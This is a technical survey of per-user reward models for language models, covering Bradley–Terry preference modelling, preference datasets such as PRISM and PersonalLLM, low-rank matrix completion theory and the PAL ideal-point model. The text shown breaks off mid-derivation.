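# Per-user reward models for language models: collaborative filtering, low-rank preference matrices and their limits

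## Why one reward model per person, and what data there are to learn it from

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers by predicting how much people will like them. Developers use reward models in the later stages of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to reproduce their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It usually trains a single reward model on everybody's choices, as if everybody had the same taste.

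Per-user reward models score the same answer differently for different people. A long technical explanation might score high for an engineer and low for somebody who wanted one line. Learning these scores separately for each person is difficult because hardly anyone will compare hundreds of answers to get a chatbot that suits them. Much of the work since 2024 therefore borrows from collaborative filtering, which film services use to predict what a subscriber will enjoy based on people with similar ratings. If tastes vary along a few shared dimensions, as this approach assumes, a handful of comparisons is enough to estimate where a new user falls on them.

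### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is a prompt $x$, two responses $y$ and $y'$, and one person's choice between them. A prompt together with one response to it is an item. The reward function $r(x, y)$ gives each item a number, and the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a statistics paper of 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ as

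$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the model gives one response a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the first response wins 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and equal rewards would give 50%.

Training compares these predictions with what people chose. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen response. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty over all comparisons, which raises the scores of responses that people chose and lowers the scores of those they passed over.

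The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out that a choice alone also carries little information about the scale of a person's rewards. When each user has a separate reward function, the scales can differ widely, which makes it harder to train one language model against all the reward functions.

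### What pooling loses

A pooled model is a single reward model trained on everybody's comparisons without regard to who made them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. If a system cannot tell users apart, it can always give the majority's answer, in which case 49% of users always get the answer they don't prefer, or it can give each answer as often as people prefer it, in which case everybody gets the answer they don't prefer about half the time.

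A pooled Bradley–Terry model fits this question best with a reward difference of $\ln(51/49)$, or 0.04. That difference implies near-indifference, although there may be nobody in the population who is nearly indifferent. Poddar and colleagues give a similar example with two groups of users, one of which likes detailed answers and the other concise ones. The pooled model averages their preferences and rates both answers as equally good.

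The 51/49 split has another possible source, though. Perhaps every single user is torn, and would pick the first answer 51 times out of 100. Then there is nothing to gain from knowing who is asking. Barreto and colleagues separate the two situations with a small game. Write $z(h)$ for the probability that user $h$ prefers the first answer. A player who must choose an answer before learning who the user is can expect to satisfy the user with probability

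$$\max\big(\mathbb{E}[z(h)],\; 1-\mathbb{E}[z(h)]\big),$$

while a player who learns the user's identity first can expect

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z(h),\; 1-z(h))\big].$$

The second quantity is never smaller than the first. In a population of two firm camps it is 1, against 0.51 for the player who chooses blind. In a population of people who waver, both are 0.51. Pooled data look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparisons labelled by rater. Barreto and colleagues regard this as a light requirement, since an anonymous rater number is enough. They also caution that where users agree, a model that distinguishes between them will in general need more data to reach the same error than one that does not.

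Real pooled models fall short of even the modest ideal of outputting 0.04 for an evenly split question. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on two collections of judgements about pairs of answers: MultiPref, with four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with three to five for each of 12,000. The models gave much the same reward gaps on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs where they agreed, even when the training data included every individual judgement instead of the majority vote. A language model that learns from such rewards therefore gets about as strong a signal on matters of taste as on matters where people agree.

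*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) measures how much people differ over whole chatbots. It identifies the language model that a representative sample of Americans would most often rate highest when it appeared beside three others chosen at random. The best model won 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so there is a shared sense of quality, but no model was most people's first choice. Some of that spread must come from chance variation in the quality of individual answers, so the 45% is weaker evidence of differences in taste than it may seem.

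### Many users, few comparisons each

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) rejects a separate reward model for every user as impractical. Nobody can gather enough data from each person, and nobody wants to store a large model for each of them, or even a set of adapter weights (a small add-on that modifies a large model). The shortage of data is the harder problem. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 5 to 15 comparisons are usually available per user. Bose and colleagues use a reward model that represents each item as a list of 4,096 numbers. Fitting only the last layer of such a model to one person would mean estimating 4,096 coefficients from perhaps ten choices, each of which carries at most one bit of information.

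*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) shares most of the reward model between users and estimates a few coefficients for each, which is simpler and takes less data than learning a whole reward model per user.

The idea is easiest to see in a table. Give every user a row and every item a column, and let each entry be the reward that the user attaches to the item. This is the preference matrix. Almost all of its entries are unknown, and even the known part consists of comparisons between entries, never of the entries themselves. Without further assumptions nobody could fill in the rest. The usual assumption is that the matrix has low rank, which means that a small number of shared dimensions is enough to reproduce it. In the notation of Bose and colleagues, with $N$ users, $M$ items and rank $B$,

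$$P = WR,$$

where $R$ has $B$ rows, each of which scores all the items in one particular way, and $W$ has one row per user. The rows of $R$ make up the reward basis. A user's row in $W$ holds the user weights, which determine how much each member of the basis counts for that person.

A basis might consist of two functions, labeled here as thoroughness and warmth, though a learned basis has no such labels. Answer A scores 3 for thoroughness and 1 for warmth, and answer B scores 1 and 2. A user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 has a reward of 2.6 for A and 1.2 for B, and by the Bradley–Terry formula will choose A about 80% of the time. A user with the weights reversed has rewards of 1.4 and 1.8, and will choose A about 40% of the time. The two users share the basis and differ only in their weights. At a realistic size of 1,000 users and 10,000 items, the full matrix has ten million entries, but at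 rank 5 the factors $W$ and $R$ hold only 55,000 numbers in total.

The classical matrix method works only if users have judged some of the same items, because otherwise nothing in the matrix connects one user's row to another's. This overlap is large for film ratings, since thousands of people watch the same film. Chatbot conversations have almost none, because people write their own prompts and the model writes a new answer each time, so nearly every column of the matrix has a single entry or pair of entries. Later methods compute the reward basis from the text of the prompt and the answer, so judgments of similar items can partly make up for the lack of identical ones.

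The last distinction is between seen users, whose comparisons trained the reward basis, and unseen users, who arrive afterwards. For an unseen user, the system keeps the basis fixed and estimates only the user's weights from a few comparisons, which is called few-shot adaptation. Predicting choices on new prompts is easier for seen users, and a method that does well on them can still fail on unseen users. A service that takes on new customers needs a method that works for unseen users.

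### Real people, mostly judging different things

PRISM has become the standard source of real preferences for this research. To build it, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that touched their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four language models from a pool of 21 answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The participant then continued with the highest-scoring model, rating two new answers from it at every turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses.

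The number of comparisons per person depends on how researchers count and split the data. Counting each turn as one comparison gives a median of 19. Ryan and colleagues formed every possible pair of answers within a turn, then filtered the data, and got a median of 22. Bose and colleagues kept people with at least six conversations, set aside half of each person's data for testing, and trained on fewer than four examples per user. Accuracy figures on PRISM from different papers can therefore be based on very different amounts of data per person.

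PRISM has almost no strict overlap, because participants wrote their own prompts, but some of those prompts meant the same thing. Kirk and colleagues searched for clusters of such prompts and found, for instance, seven religious and seven irreligious participants who had all asked whether God exists. People's ratings still differed within these clusters, so the disagreement in PRISM does not come only from people talking about different subjects.

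The Reddit TL;DR dataset, by contrast, has many judgements from each of a small number of workers. Each comparison consists of a Reddit post, two summaries of it, and the ID of the worker who chose between them. When Bose and colleagues dropped workers with fewer than 50 judgements, 40 remained, with an average of about 4,000 labelled pairs each. It is easy to estimate one person's taste from 4,000 choices, but harder to learn from 40 people how tastes vary in a population. Splitting the workers into seen and unseen users leaves only 20 to learn from.

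Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Ryan and colleagues use a version with 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about two and a half per user. The prompts come from people with something to ask, which is an advantage over paid annotation, but most visitors leave before anyone could learn much about them. Only 131 users passed the filters for the benchmark that Ryan and colleagues built from these data.

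### Datasets in which many people judge the same answers

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) criticized the answers in existing datasets more than the raters. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples that the polling company YouGov drew to represent each country. Each participant saw 20 of 60 prompts, and everyone who saw a given prompt chose from the same four answers in their own language. Three of the answers differed along a known dimension of human values, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning, and the fourth was a language model's default. Within every country, people's choices spread widely across the values. The answers of 21 language models to the same prompts did not spread widely, and in English they matched the preferences of only 41% of the people.

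This makes individual tastes hard to learn. If both answers are secular, a religious reader's choice between them reveals nothing about religion, however many such comparisons that reader makes. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this with PRISM's prompts. When they tuned language models towards a given value using PRISM's original answers, the tuned models beat the untuned ones barely more often than chance. When they instead used four deliberately different answers to each prompt, all written by a single model, the win rates rose to between 70% and 90%. A language model, rather than a person, picked the preferred answer throughout. It agreed with hand labels 86% of the time on one value dimension and 78% on the other. The experiment therefore tests what can be learned from the answers, but leaves open how well real raters would have provided that information.

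The same team then collected Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the five countries. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, more than three times as many as in PRISM. Annotators wrote some of the opening prompts themselves, and others came from a fixed list. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts from that list, so the annotators' judgments overlap there.

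This overlap is thin. Ten judgements on each shared prompt come to about 26,000, or 11% of the dataset. In a matrix of the shared prompts and all 3,603 annotators, they fill fewer than three cells in every thousand. Ten is a minimum, so the true figures are higher. The survey was far denser, with each participant answering a third of the questions and about 5,000 people judging each set of answers, but its 60 prompts are few to learn a reward basis from.

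Zhang, Milli and colleagues call Community Alignment the first preference dataset with this kind of overlap, apart from one limited to safety. The claim seems to conflict with MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators judged every pair. In its defence, the public versions of those two datasets held only combined labels until Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual ones. Collaborative filtering also needs an identifier for each annotator that stays the same across items, because four opinions on a pair are of little use if nobody can tell who gave them.

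Newer datasets do not necessarily prioritise overlap between annotators. *PLURAL* (2026), a preference dataset covering several countries, criticises PRISM for its lack of diversity in values and its tilt towards the West, and aims at models adapted to a country rather than a person. Its experiments with Community Alignment keep only the prompts that annotators wrote themselves, on the grounds that these bring out people's values more clearly. This excludes the shared prompts, which matter most for the matrix method. People reveal more about their values on topics they choose, but nobody else has judged the same answers on those topics.

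### Simulated users

Many experiments avoid the shortage of data by inventing the people. Zollo and colleagues built PersonalLLM from 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight answers from strong language models, and had ten existing reward models score every answer. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten scores:

$$R^i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w^i_b \, RM_b(x,y).$$

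The experimenter draws each simulated user's weights on the ten reward models at random, and $\alpha$ controls how concentrated those weights are. At very low values, nearly all of a user's weight goes to one reward model, and at high values, users have much the same taste. The simulated users disagree enough that one answer won a majority of their votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% when Zollo and colleagues had a reward model judge on behalf of 500 written personas.

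An experimenter can create a thousand simulated users in an afternoon, have them all judge the same items or give each one different items, and know each one's true preferences. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users don't faithfully represent people, but defend the dataset as a test bed, saying that progress on it should carry over to real applications.

Results on PersonalLLM may not carry over to real users for methods that assume a low-rank preference matrix. Each simulated user's preferences are a weighted sum of the same ten reward models' scores, so the matrix has rank at most ten by construction. The low-rank assumption therefore always holds on PersonalLLM, and a method's success there cannot show that human tastes have this structure. Barreto and colleagues also worry that the ten reward models are themselves pooled models. Each reflects an average over many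 people and has probably lost some of the variety that personalisation is supposed to recover.

UltraFeedback-P is even simpler. It takes the prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and simulates two or four groups of users, with each group judging by different criteria. Everyone in a group has the same taste, so a method only has to work out which group a user belongs to.

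Researchers still use simulations like these. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on fairness in personalised reward models, tests on 100 PersonalLLM users with 20 samples each. It sets $\alpha$ to 0.001, which makes each user nearly a copy of one of the ten reward models. Its other test uses 500 simulated users of five types.

| Dataset | Users | Comparisons per user | Did users judge the same items? | Real or simulated |
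|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Median of 19 rated turns | No, own prompts | Real |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 after filtering | About 4,000 | Bose and colleagues do not report it | Real |
| Chatbot Arena | 13,383 | About 2.5 | No, own prompts | Real |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median of 67 | In part: 2,582 prompts with at least 10 annotators each | Real |
| Five-country survey (Zhang, Milli and colleagues) | 15,000 | 20 | Yes: 60 prompts, about 5,000 people each | Real |
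| PersonalLLM | As many as the experimenter wants | Experimenter's choice | Experimenter's choice | Simulated |
| UltraFeedback-P | Two or four groups | Experimenter's choice | Experimenter's choice | Simulated |

### What annotators disagree about

All of these methods treat a difference between two people's choices as a difference in taste. Annotators were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. To find out why, Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, allowing more than one cause per pair. They used 100 pairs from each dataset to draw up the categories and 50 more to check them. Because the samples were small and the readers agreed with one another only moderately well, the share attributed to each cause is rough.

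Length was the most common cause of disagreement, present in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting came up in 20% and 32%, and aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing, in 14% and 22%. MultiPref annotators also differed over whether a model should have declined a request and how politely it did so, but such disagreements were rare in HelpSteer2. These findings are mostly encouraging for per-user reward models, because a liking for short answers or bullet points is plausibly stable across prompts and shared by many people, as a small reward basis requires.

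Other causes of disagreement give weaker support for per-user models. Unclear prompts accounted for 20% and 22% of cases. One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a server for PostgreSQL, a database program. One answer introduced itself as a server and described its strengths, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are fair readings of the request, so an annotator's choice depends on how they understood it. In a further 14% and 24% of cases the answers contained errors, which some annotators may have missed or thought unimportant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues count unclear prompts among the individual differences that reward models ought to respect, which is reasonable for a pooled model but riskier for a model of one person. If that model learns from only ten comparisons, two or three decided by a misreading or an overlooked mistake can shift the user weights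 considerably, and that shift will carry over to every later prompt.

A choice shows which answer a person preferred but not why, which Ryan and colleagues call the problem of preference attribution. Asking people for their reasons would help. Community Alignment includes written explanations for 44% of its comparisons, whereas PRISM's participants generally commented on a whole conversation after it ended.

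## Filling in a preference matrix from pairwise comparisons

Engineers developed the matrix method for catalogues, whose items exist before anybody rates them. A film service offers everyone the same few thousand titles, so every user's row has the same columns. If the preference matrix has low rank, so that $P = WR$, an algorithm can calculate a user's reward for a film they have never seen. Mathematicians call this problem matrix completion and write $r$ for the rank, which Bose and colleagues call $B$.

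At rank one, each user has a single weight, each item has a single score, and a reward is the product of the two. Suppose one user's rewards for two films are 4 and 2, and another user's reward for the first film is 2. The second user's weight must be half the first user's, so the missing reward is 1. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, give the general rule. Suppose $r$ users have judged every item and every user has judged the same $r$ items. Put those rows and columns first and cut the matrix into four blocks. The block that nobody has observed is then

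$$P_{22} = P_{21}\,P_{11}^{-1}\,P_{12},$$

as long as the corner block $P_{11}$ has an inverse. In the example, this gives $2 \times \tfrac14 \times 2 = 1$.

With $N$ users and $M$ items, the rule uses $rM + rN - r^2$ entries, which is the number of free parameters in a matrix of rank $r$. The factors $W$ and $R$ contain $r(N+M)$ numbers, but $r^2$ of these are redundant because replacing $W$ with $WQ$ and $R$ with $Q^{-1}R$, for any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $Q$, can change the users' weights and the reward basis without changing the product $WR$. In the earlier example of 1,000 users and 10,000 items at rank 5, this lowers the count from 55,000 to 54,975.

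Candès and Recht advise against using the rule on real data. It fails if even one entry in the chosen rows or columns is missing, ignores every rating outside them, and amplifies noise through its matrix inverse. Comparisons depend only on differences between rewards, so even unlimited data would leave the matrix undetermined without a convention to fix each user's baseline. *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Lu and Negahban, 2014) therefore requires each user's rewards to sum to zero.

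### Fitting the matrix

Candès and Recht point out that finding the lowest-rank matrix that agrees with the data is impractical, because the known exact algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the matrix. They minimise the nuclear norm instead. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. Minimising this sum tends to drive the small singular values to zero. It is also a convex problem, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

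Lu and Negahban apply this idea to choices under the Bradley–Terry model. Apart from a scaling factor, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(i,\,c,\,j)} \log\!\big(1+e^{-(P_{ic}-P_{ij})}\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert P\rVert_*,$$

where each of the $n$ terms stands for one occasion on which user $i$ chose item $c$ over item $j$. The first part is the usual penalty for improbable choices, averaged over the data. The second part is the nuclear norm, and $\lambda$ determines how strongly the method favours a low rank over a close fit.

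The convex version has one unknown for every entry of the matrix, or ten million in the example above. *Preference Completion* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) also presents a version that works directly on the two factors and has only 55,000 unknowns. It alternates between estimating the user weights with the item scores fixed and re-estimating the scores with the weights fixed. The user step splits into a separate problem for each person, with $r$ unknowns each, so these can be solved in parallel. The item step doesn't split by item, because each comparison involves two items. Few-shot adaptation runs the user step once for a new user.

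This alternating approach solves a non-convex problem, so the guarantees that Park and colleagues prove for the convex version don't cover it. Practitioners tend to use it anyway. Jain and Kar (2017), in *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning*, report that direct non-convex methods for problems such as matrix completion are often at least ten times faster than convex ones, with similar accuracy.

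### How much data is enough

Candès and Recht proved that nuclear-norm minimisation recovers most $n \times n$ matrices of rank $r$ exactly, with very high probability, from

$$m \ge C\,n^{1.2}\,r\log n$$

entries chosen uniformly at random, where $C$ is a constant. This holds for ranks up to about $n^{0.2}$, and for higher ranks the exponent rises to 1.25. Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, showed that any method whatsoever needs on the order of $nr\log n$ entries, and that nuclear-norm minimisation comes within logarithmic factors of this. In the same year, Recht, in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* (2009), gave a short proof that the number of parameters times the square of a logarithm is enough.

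For 10,000 users, 10,000 items and rank 5, the matrix has 100 million entries and about 100,000 free parameters. Without constants, the lower limit of Candès and Tao is about 460,000 entries, and the original bound of Candès and Recht is 2.9 million. The constants are not known to be small, so these figures only give a sense of scale.

The logarithm appears because randomly placed entries can leave some rows empty. If $m$ entries fall at random on $n$ rows, about $n e^{-m/n}$ rows receive none, and that number drops below one only when $m$ exceeds $n \log n$. No method can fill in the row of a user with no ratings or the column of an item that nobody has rated. *Sufficient conditions for bipartite rigidity, symmetric completability and hyperconnectivity of graphs* (2025) shows that, for any fixed rank, about $n \log n$ random entries are also enough in principle to determine all but exceptional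 matrices, where $n$ is the larger dimension. The result assumes exact entries and does not provide an algorithm for finding the matrix.

The recovery theorems also require the shared dimensions to be spread out over many users and many items. Candès and Recht illustrate this with a matrix that has a 1 in one corner and zeros everywhere else. Its rank is one, but a random sample of 90% of its entries would contain only zeros one time in ten. They measure how concentrated the dimensions are with a number called coherence, which is lowest when all users contribute equally to the shared dimensions and highest when one dimension belongs to a single user. A taste that few people share is therefore harder to recover than a common one, even if the matrix has low rank.

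Comparisons might seem to need far more data than ratings, since each one reveals only which of two rewards is larger. Lu and Negahban found that the order of magnitude is the same. The squared error of their estimate shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{r\,d\log d}{n},$$

where $d$ is the average of the number of users and the number of items, and $n$ is the number of comparisons. They checked the formula on simulated rank-4 matrices with between 100 and 250 users and as many items. Larger matrices needed more data, but the error curves lined up once they divided the number of comparisons by $rd\log d$.

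The error bound gets worse when preferences are very strong, because it takes many comparisons to tell a user who picks one answer 98% of the time from one who picks it 99.9% of the time. Lu and Negahban compare this to measuring the bias of a coin that nearly always lands heads. In the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison in which the user picks one answer 98% of the time carries about a thirteenth as much information about the size of the reward difference as a comparison between two equally good answers.

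Park and colleagues express the requirement per user. To predict everyone's choices accurately, it is enough for each user to supply about

$$r\left(1+\frac{M}{N}\right)\log^2(N+M)$$

comparisons, and no method can do with fewer than about $r(1+M/N)$. With 1,000 users, 10,000 items and rank 5, the lower limit is 55 comparisons each. The sufficient number, again without its constant, is about 4,800, which nobody would sit through, so the theorem gives no assurance at the 5 to 15 comparisons per person that chatbot datasets typically offer.

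The lower limit per person depends on the ratio $M/N$. If 100,000 people used the same catalogue of 10,000 items, the limit would fall to 5.5 comparisons each, because more people would share the comparisons needed to learn the item scores. Collaborative filtering therefore works best with many users and a catalogue that doesn't grow with them.

### Why people have to judge the same items

An item has $r$ unknown scores, one for each function in the reward basis. Suppose an algorithm already knows every user's weights exactly. One user's rating of the item then gives one equation,

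$$P_{ij} = w_{i1}R_{1j} + \dots + w_{ir}R_{rj},$$

and $r$ unknowns need at least $r$ equations, so at least $r$ different people have to rate the item. The same argument applies to rows. Even if all the item scores are known, a user has to rate at least $r$ items before the equations determine that user's weights. An item that only one person has judged can never be placed when the rank exceeds one.

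Suppose a user weights thoroughness at 0.8 and warmth at 0.2, and their reward for an answer is 2.6. The answer may score 3 for thoroughness and 1 for warmth, but scores of 2 and 5 would give the same reward. For a second user with the weights reversed, the first pair of scores gives a reward of 1.4 and the second gives 4.4. More ratings from the first user on other answers cannot show which pair is right.

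Even with enough known entries in total, a low-rank matrix may not be uniquely determined. *A Combinatorial Algebraic Approach for the Identifiability of Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2012) gives two patterns of 12 known entries in a four-by-four matrix of rank 2, exactly the $r(N+M-r)$ needed. One pattern determines the matrix, but the other allows two different completions.

Whether the known entries determine the rest of the matrix depends on how they connect users and items. These connections form a graph with a point for each user and each item, and a line between a user and an item if the user rated it. *The Algebraic Combinatorial Approach for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2012) relates this graph to whether a typical matrix can be completed. *Identifiability in Two-Layer Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2021) restates the result that the known entries determine a rank-one matrix without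 zeros if and only if the graph is in one piece. *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory* (2009) shows that the smallest graph that works is a tree. With $N$ users and $M$ items, a tree has $N+M-1$ lines, which matches the number of free parameters in a rank-one matrix.

Suppose users A and B judge only items 1 and 2, while users C and D judge only items 3 and 4. Let the rank be one and A's weight be 2. The table shows three versions of the second block, which all fit C's and D's choices equally well.

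| Version of the second block | Weights of C and D | Scores of items 3 and 4 | C's reward difference, 3 minus 4 | D's reward difference, 3 minus 4 | Probability that A prefers 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 2 | 1 | 98% |
| Signs reversed | −1 and −0.5 | −1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 2% |
| Scores divided by ten | 10 and 5 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 2 | 1 | 60% |

The data cannot show whether A would choose item 3 or item 4, however many times C and D repeat their judgements. Penalising the nuclear norm fixes the scale of the second block but not its sign, because the fit and its mirror image have the same nuclear norm. A matrix with zeros in all the cross-block entries also has this norm, and those zeros amount to no prediction.

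If A also rated item 3 numerically, that rating would connect the two blocks and fix both sign and scale. At rank $r$, the second block can have its own mixing matrix $Q$ with $r^2$ free numbers, so aligning the two blocks takes at least $r^2$ ratings connecting them, or 25 at rank 5.

PRISM has fewer ratings than a preference matrix of any rank has free parameters. Apart from chance repeats, each of its 68,371 answers has one rater. A rank-one matrix with 1,500 users and 68,371 answers has 69,870 free parameters, and a rank-two matrix has 139,738. Comparisons provide even less data because they only use differences between answers within the same turn. This removes one value for each of the 27,172 turns and leaves 41,199.

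Recruiting more people in the same way would not help, because each new participant would add about 46 new answers and one new row, and so at least 47 unknowns for 46 ratings. The graph linking users to items would still have a separate piece for each participant. The classical method could fit the ratings in PRISM perfectly without predicting anything about a participant's next conversation.

Community Alignment does only slightly better. Each of its 2,582 shared prompts has ten judges, so the average annotator would have judged about seven of them. Seven choices are enough to estimate a few user weights at best, since each gives much less information than a numerical rating. Bose and colleagues address this by computing the reward basis from the text of an answer, so items no longer need their own columns of unknown scores.

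### When people choose what they rate

The theorems assume that the known entries are chosen at random. Real ratings are spread far less evenly. *Collaborative Filtering with Information-Rich and Information-Sparse Entities* (Zhu, Ying and colleagues, 2014) reports that 38 of the 6,040 users in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, rated more than 1,000 of its 3,952 films, while over 73% rated fewer than 200. In the Yahoo! song ratings used in *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018), 97.6% of the entries are missing, and the share ranges from 35% to 99% across users and from 64% to 99.6% across songs.

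Uneven data mostly means that some rows and columns have too few entries. A more serious problem arises when people's opinions affect which items they rate. Statisticians call the resulting gaps data missing not at random. Suppose 30% of users would like a song and 70% would dislike it. If 90% of the first group listen to the song and rate it, but only 10% of the second group do, 79% of the ratings will be favourable. A model trained on these ratings will recommend the song to people who were right to avoid it. Testing the model on held-out ratings from the same source won't reveal the mistake, because those ratings have the same bias.

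Researchers can keep users' own choices from affecting a test set by choosing the items that users rate. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) describes a study that did this with users of Yahoo!'s internet radio service in 2006. The study drew 35,786 users, but the analysis concentrates on 5,400 who already had at least ten ratings of their own on record. Each of the 5,400 rated ten more songs chosen for them, and these ratings formed the test set.

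A common correction in training is to weight each rating by the inverse of its chance of being observed. This would restore the true 30% in the example, but it requires knowing those chances. *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* estimates them by assuming that they also form a low-rank matrix, and warns that one of its estimators may not converge under some patterns of missing data. Weighting can't help if the chance is zero, and in PRISM the chance that anyone but the prompt's writer rates an answer is practically zero.

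Comparisons avoid part of the bias because they record what a person turned down. Yang (2010) argues in *Local Optimality of User Choices and Collaborative Competitive Filtering* that recommender systems waste this information when they store only the item a user picked and treat everything else as missing. Choosing *Die Hard* from a general list suggests that a user likes action films, but choosing it over *Terminator* suggests that they like Bruce Willis. A model trained only on chosen items also tends to predict that everybody likes everything. Yang models the choice from the whole set on offer, using a formula that reduces to Bradley–Terry for two items. On a commercial recommender, this improved click prediction by up to 13%.

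Participants' choices still affect which comparisons they make. Kirk and colleagues found that participants' backgrounds had some influence on the topics they raised, although every topic attracted a mixed group. If religious participants mostly discuss religion and others mostly discuss work, it may be hard to separate differences in taste from differences in subject. Kirk and colleagues also report that the answers in later turns, which all came from the participant's top-rated model, were more alike than those in the first turn and received closer scores. Much of the data therefore consists of comparisons between similar answers from a model the participant already liked.

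### New users and new items

In recommender systems, the cold-start problem is how to handle a new user or item that has no ratings. For a new user, the system can begin with the average user's weights and adjust them as ratings come in. A new item needs ratings from at least $r$ users whose weights are already known. Few-shot adaptation solves for one new row without refitting the whole matrix. Zhu and colleagues object that matrix factorisation has to start again from the whole matrix whenever rows or columns arrive, but that is true only if the developer also wants to improve the basis.

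Systems can also use information other than ratings to find similar users. Yakhchi (2020), in *Learning Complex Users' Preferences for Recommender Systems*, notes that recommenders may fail altogether when users have no rated items in common. Her system instead matches users by personality traits, which it infers from their writing. This works only if personality predicts taste in the items being recommended, which no one can check from the ratings while there is no overlap.

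A new film has few ratings for its first days or weeks, and then its column fills up. A chatbot's answer rarely gets a second rater, so in a chatbot dataset the classical method always has as little data on each item as it would on a new film.

### Low rank or clusters

Zhu and colleagues compare the low-rank assumption with the stronger assumption that users fall into $K$ clusters whose members share the same preferences. A clustered matrix has at most $K$ distinct rows, so its rank is at most $K$, but a matrix of rank at most $K$ can have more than $K$ distinct rows. For example, a low-rank matrix can include a user who weights thoroughness and warmth equally, whereas a model with one cluster for each trait would have to assign that user to one or the other.

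Clustering only the users hardly reduces the total amount of data needed. Zhu and colleagues prove that $MK$ entries are necessary, since the system has to learn each cluster's opinion of each item. With 10,000 items and five clusters, that is 50,000 entries, compared with 54,975 free parameters for 1,000 users at rank 5. Clustering does reduce the amount of data each person has to provide. A new user only has to be matched to one of five clusters, which could in principle take just three well-chosen comparisons if the user answered without error, while estimating five continuous weights takes many more.

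The total falls sharply if items form clusters too. Five groups of users and five groups of items leave a table of only 25 opinions, although the system still has to work out which users and items belong in each group. Zhu and colleagues find the groups by comparing users through the few people who have rated many items, then take a majority vote within each pair of user and item groups.

Zhu and colleagues tested their clustering method against alternating minimisation on MovieLens and Netflix ratings. The overall error rates were similar, but clustering did significantly better for the majority of users, who had rated only a few items. The cruder assumption that users fall into clusters can therefore give better predictions when data are scarce, even if few people match their cluster exactly. Zhu and colleagues add that nobody can check either assumption directly, because the complete matrix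 is unknown. The only test is how well each one predicts ratings withheld from the algorithm.

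## PAL: each user as a mixture of a few typical preferences

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), short for pluralistic alignment, learns a few typical preferences, called prototypes, and describes each user as a mixture of them. This is a compromise between sorting users into clusters and placing them along shared dimensions. PAL computes an answer's position from its text, so it can score an answer that nobody has rated, and users don't need to have judged the same items.

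### Ideal points

PAL builds on a model that the psychologist Clyde Coombs published in 1950. Each option is a point in a space of attributes. Each person has a point in the same space, their ideal point, and tends to choose whichever option lies nearer to it. If two answers $y$ and $y'$ lie at $v$ and $v'$, and the person's ideal point is $a$, then

$$P(y \succ y') = h\big(\lVert v'-a\rVert^2 - \lVert v-a\rVert^2\big),$$

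where $h$ is an increasing function that turns the difference into a probability. If $h$ is the logistic function, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of minus the squared distance.

Ideal points suit preferences for a moderate amount of something. A user whose ideal length is 200 words, for example, can dislike both a 20-word answer and a 2,000-word one. By contrast, a user with a positive weight on thoroughness always gives a more thorough answer a higher reward, other things being equal.

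The two kinds of model are closer than they look. Expanding the square gives

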